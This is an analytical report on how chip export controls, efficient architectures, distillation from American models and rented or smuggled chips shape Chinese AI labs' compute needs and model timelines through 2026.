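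Epoch AI's essay puts the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM at 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. On that trend, a lab with ten times the computing gets a gain 2.6 times as large. If a new design scaled the same way, it would widen a tenfold gap in computing to an effective gap of about 26 times.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a lab lacks the computing to use them. It treats the evidence that progress favours large scales as conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments on such small models. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at every size, while Sanderson and colleagues expect it to help large models most. For labs that already train at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, the penalty could range from nothing to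 the factor of 2.6.

Barnett (2025) concludes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The paper estimates how much computing was used in the research that introduced 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training runs, because they only made the same calculations faster.

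However, the computing used in such papers is rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H200s, roughly what several large Chinese internet companies have each received, could do that much computing in about three days. A lab with such a cluster could manage one experiment of this size, but it may need dozens to find a design that works.

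Barnett also counts only published experiments, which leaves out most failed attempts and later tests at full scale. A shortage probably does the most harm by limiting those tests, because a good design can fail in a small experiment, as the trials of sparse attention show. DeepSeek tests its techniques extensively on small models, then briefly on larger ones, before it commits to a full run. A lab that lacks the computing for the larger tests has to commit with less evidence that a technique will work.

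### Whether the restrictions produced these designs

Economists call it induced innovation when a higher price for something leads firms to invent ways of using less of it. Chinese labs look like a good example. DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they had designed V3 around the limits of their hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money (quoted in Sanderson and colleagues). Epoch AI adds that a lab with small training runs loses less if a risky design fails, so it can experiment more boldly than a lab whose runs cost many times as much.

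Llama 3.1 405B gives this argument some support. Meta had plenty of chips and chose a dense design that needed ten times as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3. With fewer chips, Meta might have chosen a different design.

Most of the basic ideas behind these designs are older than the restrictions or came from outside China. The mixture of experts dates from 1991, and researchers at Google applied it to language models in 2017. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both date from 2019. Multi-token prediction and Muon appeared in 2024, but neither began in China. Barnett found 17 innovations in DeepSeek's V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. That share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. Google did much of the early work on sparse models despite having more computing than almost anyone, so labs clearly look for savings even when computing is plentiful.

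The clearest case of a design shaped by scarce hardware is DeepSeek V3's rule that a token may use experts on at most four servers. The rule was a workaround for one cluster, and DeepSeek dropped it in V4 after better communication software made it unnecessary.

Lack of capital would also push a lab to economize, with or without a ban. Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* reproduces in English a transcript, obtained by the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech, of a talk to investors. Wu did not check whether the talk took place. In the transcript, Liang says that chips are hard to get in China and that DeepSeek has far less capital than American labs, but elsewhere insists that money is not a problem. Liang also attributes the company's low costs partly to its vision and says that American labs never developed the same skill because they didn't have to.

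Price competition is a third explanation, and it fits the fact that so many of the savings make models cheaper to use. Liang expects cost to be the main difference between AI companies. But Liang also says in the transcript that doubling DeepSeek's prices would hardly reduce use, so competition may not have forced the company to cut costs. A lab with too few chips also needs them to serve its users, so the shortage could equally have led it to make its models cheaper to use.

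The restrictions probably made Chinese labs adopt known ideas sooner and work harder on the details. The evidence doesn't support the claim that the labs would have used wasteful designs without the restrictions.

A more efficient design doesn't necessarily reduce the computing a lab uses for training. According to Wu's transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek sets the size of a model by the computing it has, and that higher efficiency lets it train a bigger one. V4-Pro is consistent with this, since DeepSeek improved its recipe and then used three times as many operations as for V3. If a lab always uses all the chips it can get, a shortage makes its next model weaker than it would have been with more chips, but doesn't raise the amount of computing used to train it.

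## Training on the outputs of stronger models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict sense of the term, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. A lab that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text, but people now call training on that text distillation too.

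Distillation from a rival's model mainly helps labs that are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from, whereas every lab can adopt a published design.

### How a lab distils a model

The lab first collects prompts, usually for skills that its own model (the student) lacks, such as writing software. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. After discarding the bad answers, it trains the student to predict the rest token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The student then improves through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade answers for this stage.

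Training on a stronger model's outputs can require little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. This case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to labs short of computing because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

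Distillation saves computing because a model needs far more of it to find a good solution than to copy one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. In reinforcement learning, it must generate about 10 million tokens on average to get one correct solution to learn from. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs only about 20,000. The teacher's developer has already used computing for the pre-training, reinforcement learning and many failed experiments that made it this good, and the student's developer pays only for its answers.

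DeepSeek used around 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to distil R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, into smaller models. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 620 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek's H800s reached when training V3. A lab that had to buy the answers would pay $60,000 at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens.

### What the measurements show

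The students in the table are Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compiled their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of mostly easier mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
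| Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student performs fairly close to R1, but it has nearly as many active parameters. If Alibaba pre-trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the pre-training took 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 14% less than V3's. This student therefore saves mostly memory, since it has 32 billion parameters in total and R1 has 671 billion. The smallest student would have saved far more computing, but on GPQA it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

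Epoch AI also found that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. The savings differ so much between the two tests that neither figure describes a model as a whole.

There is little evidence on broader abilities. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore a sixth of the pre-training operations. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that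 need a lot of factual knowledge.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, because the largest gains are on narrow benchmarks and student models lose abilities as they get smaller. A lab with a tenth of a leader's computing and a threefold saving would still have only about a third of the computing it needed to match the leader.

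Distillation saves this much computing only if it lets a lab pre-train a smaller model or use less text. V3's post-training took so few chip-hours that reducing them would have saved almost nothing. Labs that now use much more computing for reinforcement learning can save more by starting it with a distilled model that already solves many of the problems.

### The allegations

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named more labs and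 gave much larger figures.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
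| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

Anthropic makes these attributions "with high confidence", based on account and network data that outsiders can't check. It also competes with the labs it accuses and supports export controls.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much training data the labs collected. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help write its training infrastructure. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, Anthropic's chips also did some of the computing needed to serve Moonshot's users.

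If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek used to distil R1. The 12.1 million exchanges in July can't have contributed to V4, which came out in April. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the 16 million earlier exchanges, though Michael Horowitz attributes all of them to DeepSeek in the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion of V4. But Anthropic can count only the traffic to its own models, and DeepSeek may have taken more from others.

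On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made broader accusations in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claimed, as quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They added that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of directing them.

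None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

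Distillation is standard practice and isn't illegal in itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms, which forbid using Claude to train competing systems without permission. OpenAI's terms contain a similar restriction.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

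A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position between the two, writing in February that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

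No party to this dispute has published an estimate of how much computing distillation saves. The agencies claim that distillation is at the core of the labs' strategy, but a lab can rely heavily on a method that saves it little computing. Epoch AI's estimate is the best available. If training recipes improve threefold a year, a several-fold saving would equal a year or more of ordinary progress, which would make distillation a large factor. But distillation can't explain how DeepSeek kept its H800s busy despite their slow links, or why V3 needed so few operations per token.

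Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that distillation saves DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research and development, but gives no calculation. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million. Denain and Wu estimated the final run's share of spending on computing for a model at 10–23%. If that range applies to V4-Pro, DeepSeek spent $70–160 million on computing for the model. McGuire's figure is therefore plausible only as the cost of discovering the same capabilities independently, which DeepSeek might never have tried to do.

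Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because labs need advanced chips to do it at scale. The fine-tuning step gives this argument little support, since 1,000 H800s can complete 620 chip-hours in less than an hour. The argument is stronger for the steps before and after fine-tuning, because a large student model still needs full pre-training and its own reinforcement learning, and a chip shortage limits both.

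### Where the savings stop

A model trained only to imitate a stronger model is unlikely to surpass it. To do so, the lab needs its own data and reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can give a model good reasoning across many kinds of task. The lab must build environments for the model to practise in and use computing power to run its attempts, as the stronger model's developer did.

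The student model also falls behind whenever the teacher's developer releases a better one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

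American labs can limit how much Chinese labs gain from training on their models' outputs by keeping their strongest models private. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. It also reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from the better-protected Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model.

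Stolen answers may also be unreliable. The three US agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A lab that can't trust the answers it collects has to check more of them, which is easy for code it can run and hard for open-ended questions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly called distilled capabilities "fragile foundations" in an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

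### What tighter access would reveal

By November 2026, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing Chinese labs. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to a person quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Business Times.

Reduced access to stronger models offers a test of how much computing distillation saved Chinese labs. If it saved a lot, they should now need more computing to reach a given capability than they would have needed with access. The amount they need may still not rise over time, because training recipes keep improving. If recipes improve threefold a year and distillation had saved a factor of three, a lab that lost it completely would need about as many operations for the same capability in late 2027 as it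 needed with distillation in late 2026. If distillation had saved only a factor of 1.3, losing it would set the lab back about three months, which is too little to detect with current estimates of training compute.

The test is already imperfect because the labs have not lost all access. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how strong new releases from both companies helped Moonshot switch teacher models. Labs can also reuse answers they have stored, or train on the outputs of open Chinese models such as V4, which no American company can withdraw. If training costs hardly rise, distillation may have saved little, or the labs may have found other teacher models.

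The new rule on rented chips took effect in the same month, so a delay or a higher price per chip-hour is weak evidence about distillation. The number of operations is a better measure because the rule doesn't directly change it. Comparing skills would also help. Anthropic reports that the labs mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. If the computing needed for good results rises in those areas but not in factual recall, losing access to stronger models' outputs is a more likely cause than the shortage of chips.

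GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, is a poor first case for measuring how much extra computing a lab needs when it loses access to a stronger model's outputs. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size, so any extra computing would be hard to separate from the computing the design saves.

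## Fewer experiments, rented chips and delayed models

A lab uses most of its research and development computing for experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models that it doesn't release. When chips are scarce, it can cut this work to keep its next large training run at full size for a while.

### Research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for R&D when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with their estimates of what the final training runs of the labs' released models had cost, as Epoch AI had earlier done for OpenAI. The last two columns show the totals multiplied by the shares.

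| Lab and period | R&D compute spending | Share of final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as the two Chinese labs on the final training runs that produce models, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. If the estimates are about right, the gap is wider for experiments than for final runs.

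The Chinese totals come from company accounts, but the cost of the final runs is estimated. Denain and Wu calculated it from each released model's training compute, assuming 15–35% utilization for most of the work and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Because a lab pays for computing some months before a release, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. They drew utilization and price at random 50,000 times to see how much the result could vary.

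The ranges for utilization and price alone make the cost of a run uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so Z.ai's share could be anywhere between 7% and 21%. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

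The estimates for both labs have other problems. Z.ai's total covers computing it bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns, so its final runs probably took up a smaller share than estimated. Denain and Wu give a utilization for reinforcement learning of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, and the lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of that stage. If Z.ai paid twice the assumed rent for its chips, its final runs took up about a quarter of its spending instead of an eighth.

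A lab that follows others should in theory need fewer experiments. It can read what the leaders publish, pick up rumours, study how their models behave or train on their outputs. Knowing that something is possible also narrows the search. A follower should therefore spend a larger share of its computing on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

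A chip shortage would also raise the share of spending that goes to final training runs, because labs would cancel experiments. So MiniMax's 22.6% could come from learning from others, a chip shortage, or just one expensive video model.

### How scarcity works inside a lab

If MiniMax paid $2 per chip-hour, the $109 million it spent on everything except final runs bought about 55 million chip-hours. That is enough for about 200 trials, each a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. If the company lost 30% of all its chip-hours and left its final runs untouched, it could run only about 125 of these trials, a 39% reduction.

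The lab can also make each trial smaller, but small trials can mislead, as they did with sparse attention.

Scarcity can raise the computing needed per model by leading labs to cut trials. Suppose that trials use a tenth as much computing as a full run and reduce the chance that the run fails from 30% to 10%. A lab that does the trials before every attempt needs, on average, computing worth 1.22 full runs to get one success. A lab that skips them needs 1.43, or 17% more. A lab short of chips therefore has good reason to do the trials, but it may skip them if its cluster is busy and a launch date is close.

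The best account from inside a large Chinese lab comes from Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's AI division, Seed, from 2025 to 2026 and is now at Peking University. In an April 2026 interview, Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang estimated that ByteDance could complete a full round of pre-training and post-training in half a year. Zhang had heard a rumour that Google needs three months. ByteDance reserved its fastest chips for the most important teams, such as pre-training and post-training, while others, including Zhang's mathematics team, used H20s.

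Zhang thought the gap with American labs was growing because Chinese labs don't iterate fast enough, "which is definitely tied to chips". But Zhang also blamed poorer data, weaker software infrastructure and too much reliance on distillation, and noted that Google has many more researchers. The chip shortage therefore doesn't fully explain the slower iteration. Zhang worked on a side project and knew little about how many chips the company had or where they were.

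Training also competes with serving users for the same chips. *二季度资本开支翻倍增长，马化腾称要构建“全新的腾讯”* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent's managers ranked their uses for new capacity on an earnings call in August 2026. Training larger versions of the company's Hunyuan model came first, followed by running the model behind its office assistant, WorkBuddy. Tencent would rent out what was left. A lab with less money may have to put serving users before training, because revenue from users pays for its next model.

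Domestic chips relieve some of this pressure even when labs don't train on them, because using them to serve users frees Nvidia chips for training. Zhang said that Seed had some domestic chips, and that teams might consider them for running models but "definitely not for training", because they are so hard to use fully.

A shortage of money can have the same effects as a shortage of chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the limits on Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to both. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The largest Chinese companies have since sped up their spending. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 billion yuan (about $8 billion), almost three times as much as a year earlier. The supply of chips is probably the tighter limit for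 a company that can spend this much, but money may matter just as much for MiniMax, whose R&D computing cost $141 million in a year.

### Chips abroad and outside the rules

Until November 2026, large Chinese companies could get around much of the shortage by renting chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They could probably have rented in the United States as well, but the US government can more easily collect intelligence and take legal action there. Moonshot also used Nvidia chips abroad, and they were decisive for developing its Kimi K3 model, according to a report by The Information that Cornelißen (2026) summarizes in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

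Models that Chinese labs train on rented advanced chips are poor evidence of what a lab can do without such chips. Training a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia takes no more operations or chip-hours than training it on the same chips in Texas.

The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' rented capacity to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. It also estimated that this could be about a third of China's AI computing by then, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Together, these projections imply about 5.6 million H100-equivalents inside China. That is more than six times Huawei's output for 2026, so the Institute probably assumed large imports as well, but Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200.

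Chips brought into China in violation of the controls also eased the shortage. A researcher interviewed by Bloomberg estimated that they provide about a third of the AI computing inside China, with the rest split roughly evenly between Chinese chips and foreign chips that were licensed or arrived before the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The researcher called the estimate uncertain, especially for smuggled chips.

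Combined with Hutong Research's estimate of 30% for overseas data centres, this would mean that each of the three domestic parts supplies roughly 23% of Chinese companies' computing. Rented and smuggled chips together would then supply a little over half, and Chinese-made chips less than a quarter. The rented and smuggled share is more important for judging the controls. Before November 2026, Chinese companies may have had about twice as much computing as they would have had if the United States had blocked renting and smuggling from the start and nothing had replaced them.

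Chip smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and the middle of 2025. The researcher didn't know whether stricter rules had reduced it or smugglers had become better at hiding it. Prices of controlled chips in China have risen since, which fits a real decline in supply, though strong demand could also have raised them.

### What Chinese labs pay for a chip-hour

Labs rarely disclose what they pay to rent chips, so comparisons between Chinese and American labs have to rely on indirect evidence. This evidence suggests that renting a chip in China has sometimes cost much more than elsewhere and sometimes hardly more.

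The rent for an H100 server in China fell from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan a month after a boom in data-centre building in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl. For a server with eight chips, the price per chip-hour fell from about $4.30 to $1.80. The lower price is well within the range Denain and Wu assumed. Some of the new facilities left up to 80% of their capacity unused, even though the United States had banned H100 sales to China. Demand had changed because many smaller companies had given up pre-training and were adapting existing models instead.

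The leading labs may still have lacked enough chips despite this glut, because a large run needs thousands of linked chips in one place, and a lab can't assemble them from idle servers in dozens of half-empty data centres. Other rents from the period were also much higher. AReaL-Hex used a price of $5.28 an hour for an H800, nearly three times the lower H100 price. Cloud contracts differ in length and in what they include, and these differences can easily outweigh any effect of the controls on price.

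By the summer of 2026 the price of computing was rising. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in August that the company could resell computing it had ordered a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%. Lau was defending Tencent's heavy spending, so he had reason to stress the value of its orders. Rents were also rising worldwide, so the restrictions explain at most part of the increase. 黄 (2026), in *腾讯决心背水一战*, argued that the premium came from a temporary mismatch between supply and demand that would probably ease within one or two years. That was three months before the new American rule, which makes an early easing in China less likely.

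Chinese labs rented chips abroad in the same market as everyone else and probably paid similar prices. Since the new rule, B300 rents in China have risen by less than a fifth relative to American ones, a small change compared with the fivefold or sixfold difference in server prices.

Rental prices may understate the shortage because the companies with the most chips don't offer all of them for rent. Tencent kept its computing capacity for its own models although it could have sold it at a profit. A start-up that wants 5,000 linked chips for three months may find nobody willing to rent them at the advertised price, which is then a poor measure of what the missing computing is worth to the start-up.

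Higher rents, like a loss of chips, cut experiments the most. If rents rose by 30% and MiniMax kept its budget and its final runs the same, those runs would cost $41 million instead of $32 million. The remaining $100 million would buy 30% fewer chip-hours for everything else.

### After the November rule

Companies reacted within days to the new rule on chips rented abroad.

| Company | Reaction or report in November 2026 |
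|---|---|
| Tencent | Expects training of its next models to take longer |
| Alibaba | May reduce its long-term target for data centres; will train its next model on Chinese chips |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve it |
| Z.ai | Moved GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year, possibly to 2027 |
| Moonshot | May need twelve months or more between flagship models instead of six |
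| Nvidia's server partners | At least two suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia |

In August, Tencent was training a larger version of Hunyuan 4 for release later in the year, and managers expected plenty of chips by the end of 2026. On 18 November, Lau told analysts that "everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with", regardless of when they had started leasing capacity abroad. Lau added that the timelines for the next models would probably suffer. EconoTimes later reported this more firmly, as a statement that the next model would be delayed.

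According to Kok and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its expansion target. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, although it has enough money and customers. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the quarter to September, and its capital spending rose 60%, to $7.6 billion.

The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed insiders. Moonshot's longer interval between models is a forecast that assumes it loses all its computing abroad, in which case Kimi K4 would come out in the middle of 2027. Existing data centres have until February to obtain licences for their Chinese customers, so most of the rented capacity was probably still running when these reports appeared. Z.ai can hardly have missed its November target because of chips it had already lost, and better protection against distillation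 was part of the cause.

Start-ups are the most exposed. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects fierce competition for computing inside China, in which Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba can rely on their own data centres while Moonshot and MiniMax have to rent from these rivals. Listing documents show that MiniMax bought all its R&D computing as a cloud service. They also suggest that Z.ai bought most of its R&D computing from other companies.

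However, owning data centres in China gives only partial protection. If Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asia, the rule affects the computing that mattered most for training. Their servers in China can take over that work only if they have enough fast chips, linked closely enough for a large training run.

Analysts disagree about DeepSeek's prospects. Wei Sun of the market research company Counterpoint Research thinks it could be better placed than other specialized labs because it designs its software and models for efficiency and has used Huawei chips for some training. But DeepSeek tried and failed to train R2 on Huawei chips, and it must wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. Its efficient models help it serve users with fewer chips, which may be the larger advantage.

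### Later models and costlier models

A model can be delayed without needing more computing. Suppose a lab needs 20 million chip-hours for its next flagship model, experiments included, and has two clusters of about 2,300 chips each, one of them abroad. The work takes six months on both clusters and twelve on the domestic one alone. Losing the foreign cluster therefore delays the model by half a year, but the number of operations and chip-hours stays the same. The insiders' forecast for Moonshot would fit a lab that loses about half its capacity and changes nothing else.

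Because training recipes keep improving, waiting can reduce the computing needed for a fixed capability. If training efficiency triples each year, a lab that postpones a model by six months needs about 58% of the operations it would have needed on the original date.

Alibaba's move to Chinese chips could raise the number of chip-hours it needs to train a model, but not the number of operations. A move to Huawei's 910C would have the same effect. Alibaba designs its own chips, including the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful in China. How much longer training takes will depend on which chips Alibaba uses and how quickly its engineers can adapt their software.

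Over several years, delays may also increase the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a lab learns enough from each full training round to reduce that number by a factor of 1.3. A lab that completes two rounds a year, as Zhang estimates ByteDance does, would reduce it 1.7-fold in a year, while a lab that completes four, as Google is rumoured to, would reduce it 2.9-fold. After one year, the slower lab would need 1.7 times as many operations as the faster one for the same result. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the slower lab can copy some of what the faster one learns. It would also take at least one more generation of models for the difference to appear.

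## Claims that Chinese labs need four times the computing, or use a twentieth

Chinese AI executives have tried to quantify the gap between their labs and American ones. Three of the best-known figures come from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and a fourth from Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. None of these figures measures the effect of the export controls, because none compares a Chinese lab with the same lab without the controls.

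| Claim | Speaker and date | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs need 4 times the compute | Liang, July 2024 | Operations for equal results at the same date |
| DeepSeek manages with 1/20 of America's compute, up to two years later | Liang, May 2026 | Unclear, either chip fleets or training runs |
| Four Huawei cards equal one Nvidia card | Liang, May 2026 | Speed per chip |
| American computing resources are 10 to 100 times larger | Lin, January 2026 | Total capacity |

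### Liang's factor of four

Liang gave the fourfold figure in an interview with a publication of the Chinese news site 36Kr, shortly after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek designed its own model structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. Liang replied that Llama was about two generations behind the best models in training efficiency and running costs.

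Asked where that gap came from, Liang estimated that even the best Chinese work "might have a twofold gap in model structure and training dynamics", as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which means using twice the computing for the same result. He said Chinese labs might also get only half as much out of their training data, so they would need twice as much text and twice the computing to process it. Liang multiplied the two factors to estimate that Chinese labs need four times the computing.

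The ratio is therefore about operations, the C in the development-cost formula, and not about chips or prices.

Liang blamed the recipes for the gap, and the Llama example supports this. Meta could buy as many chips as it liked, yet by Liang's account its recipe was also well behind the best, so a Chinese company that copied Llama inherited an American model's inefficiency.

Liang offered no measurement, and DeepSeek probably could not have made one, since the leading American labs did not publish their recipes. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to confirm a factor of two. But the figure is plausible. In the same interview, Liang mentioned the common view that Chinese AI was one or two years behind. If recipes improve threefold a year, a lab that is 15 months behind needs about four times the operations, so the two statements may describe the same gap, one in computing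 and the other in time.

Liang complained about the ban on advanced chips later in the interview, when asked about fundraising. Commentators on export controls have since tended to combine the two answers and treat the fourfold figure as an effect of the ban. Translation may have contributed to this. MR Online's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) reprints a version from late January 2025, just after the R1 model had made DeepSeek famous, in which Liang speaks of "four times the resources", which sounds more like a shortage of chips than weak methods.

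The controls may still explain part of the gap by limiting experiments, but Liang did not make this argument in 2024. When asked that year why Chinese companies rarely innovated, he said they had enough capital but lacked confidence and the skill to organize talented people. Nobody has measured how much of the factor of four came from experiments that labs could not run.

### The leaked investor meeting

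Liang's other figures come from an online meeting with investors in May 2026, when DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. A PDF presented as the transcript spread through Chinese chat groups on 22 July, but evidence of the meeting had appeared well before then. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May what Liang had told investors about the company's priorities, and in June Liu's *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (2026) described a "four-hour meeting".

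The Chinese business site Huxiu published the text with a warning that names and numbers might be wrong, because speech-recognition software had produced it and an AI model had tidied it up without separating the speakers. Huxiu had no recording to check it against. One sentence about the cost of a frontier model refers to a model "as large as AI", presumably a transcription error for a company's name.

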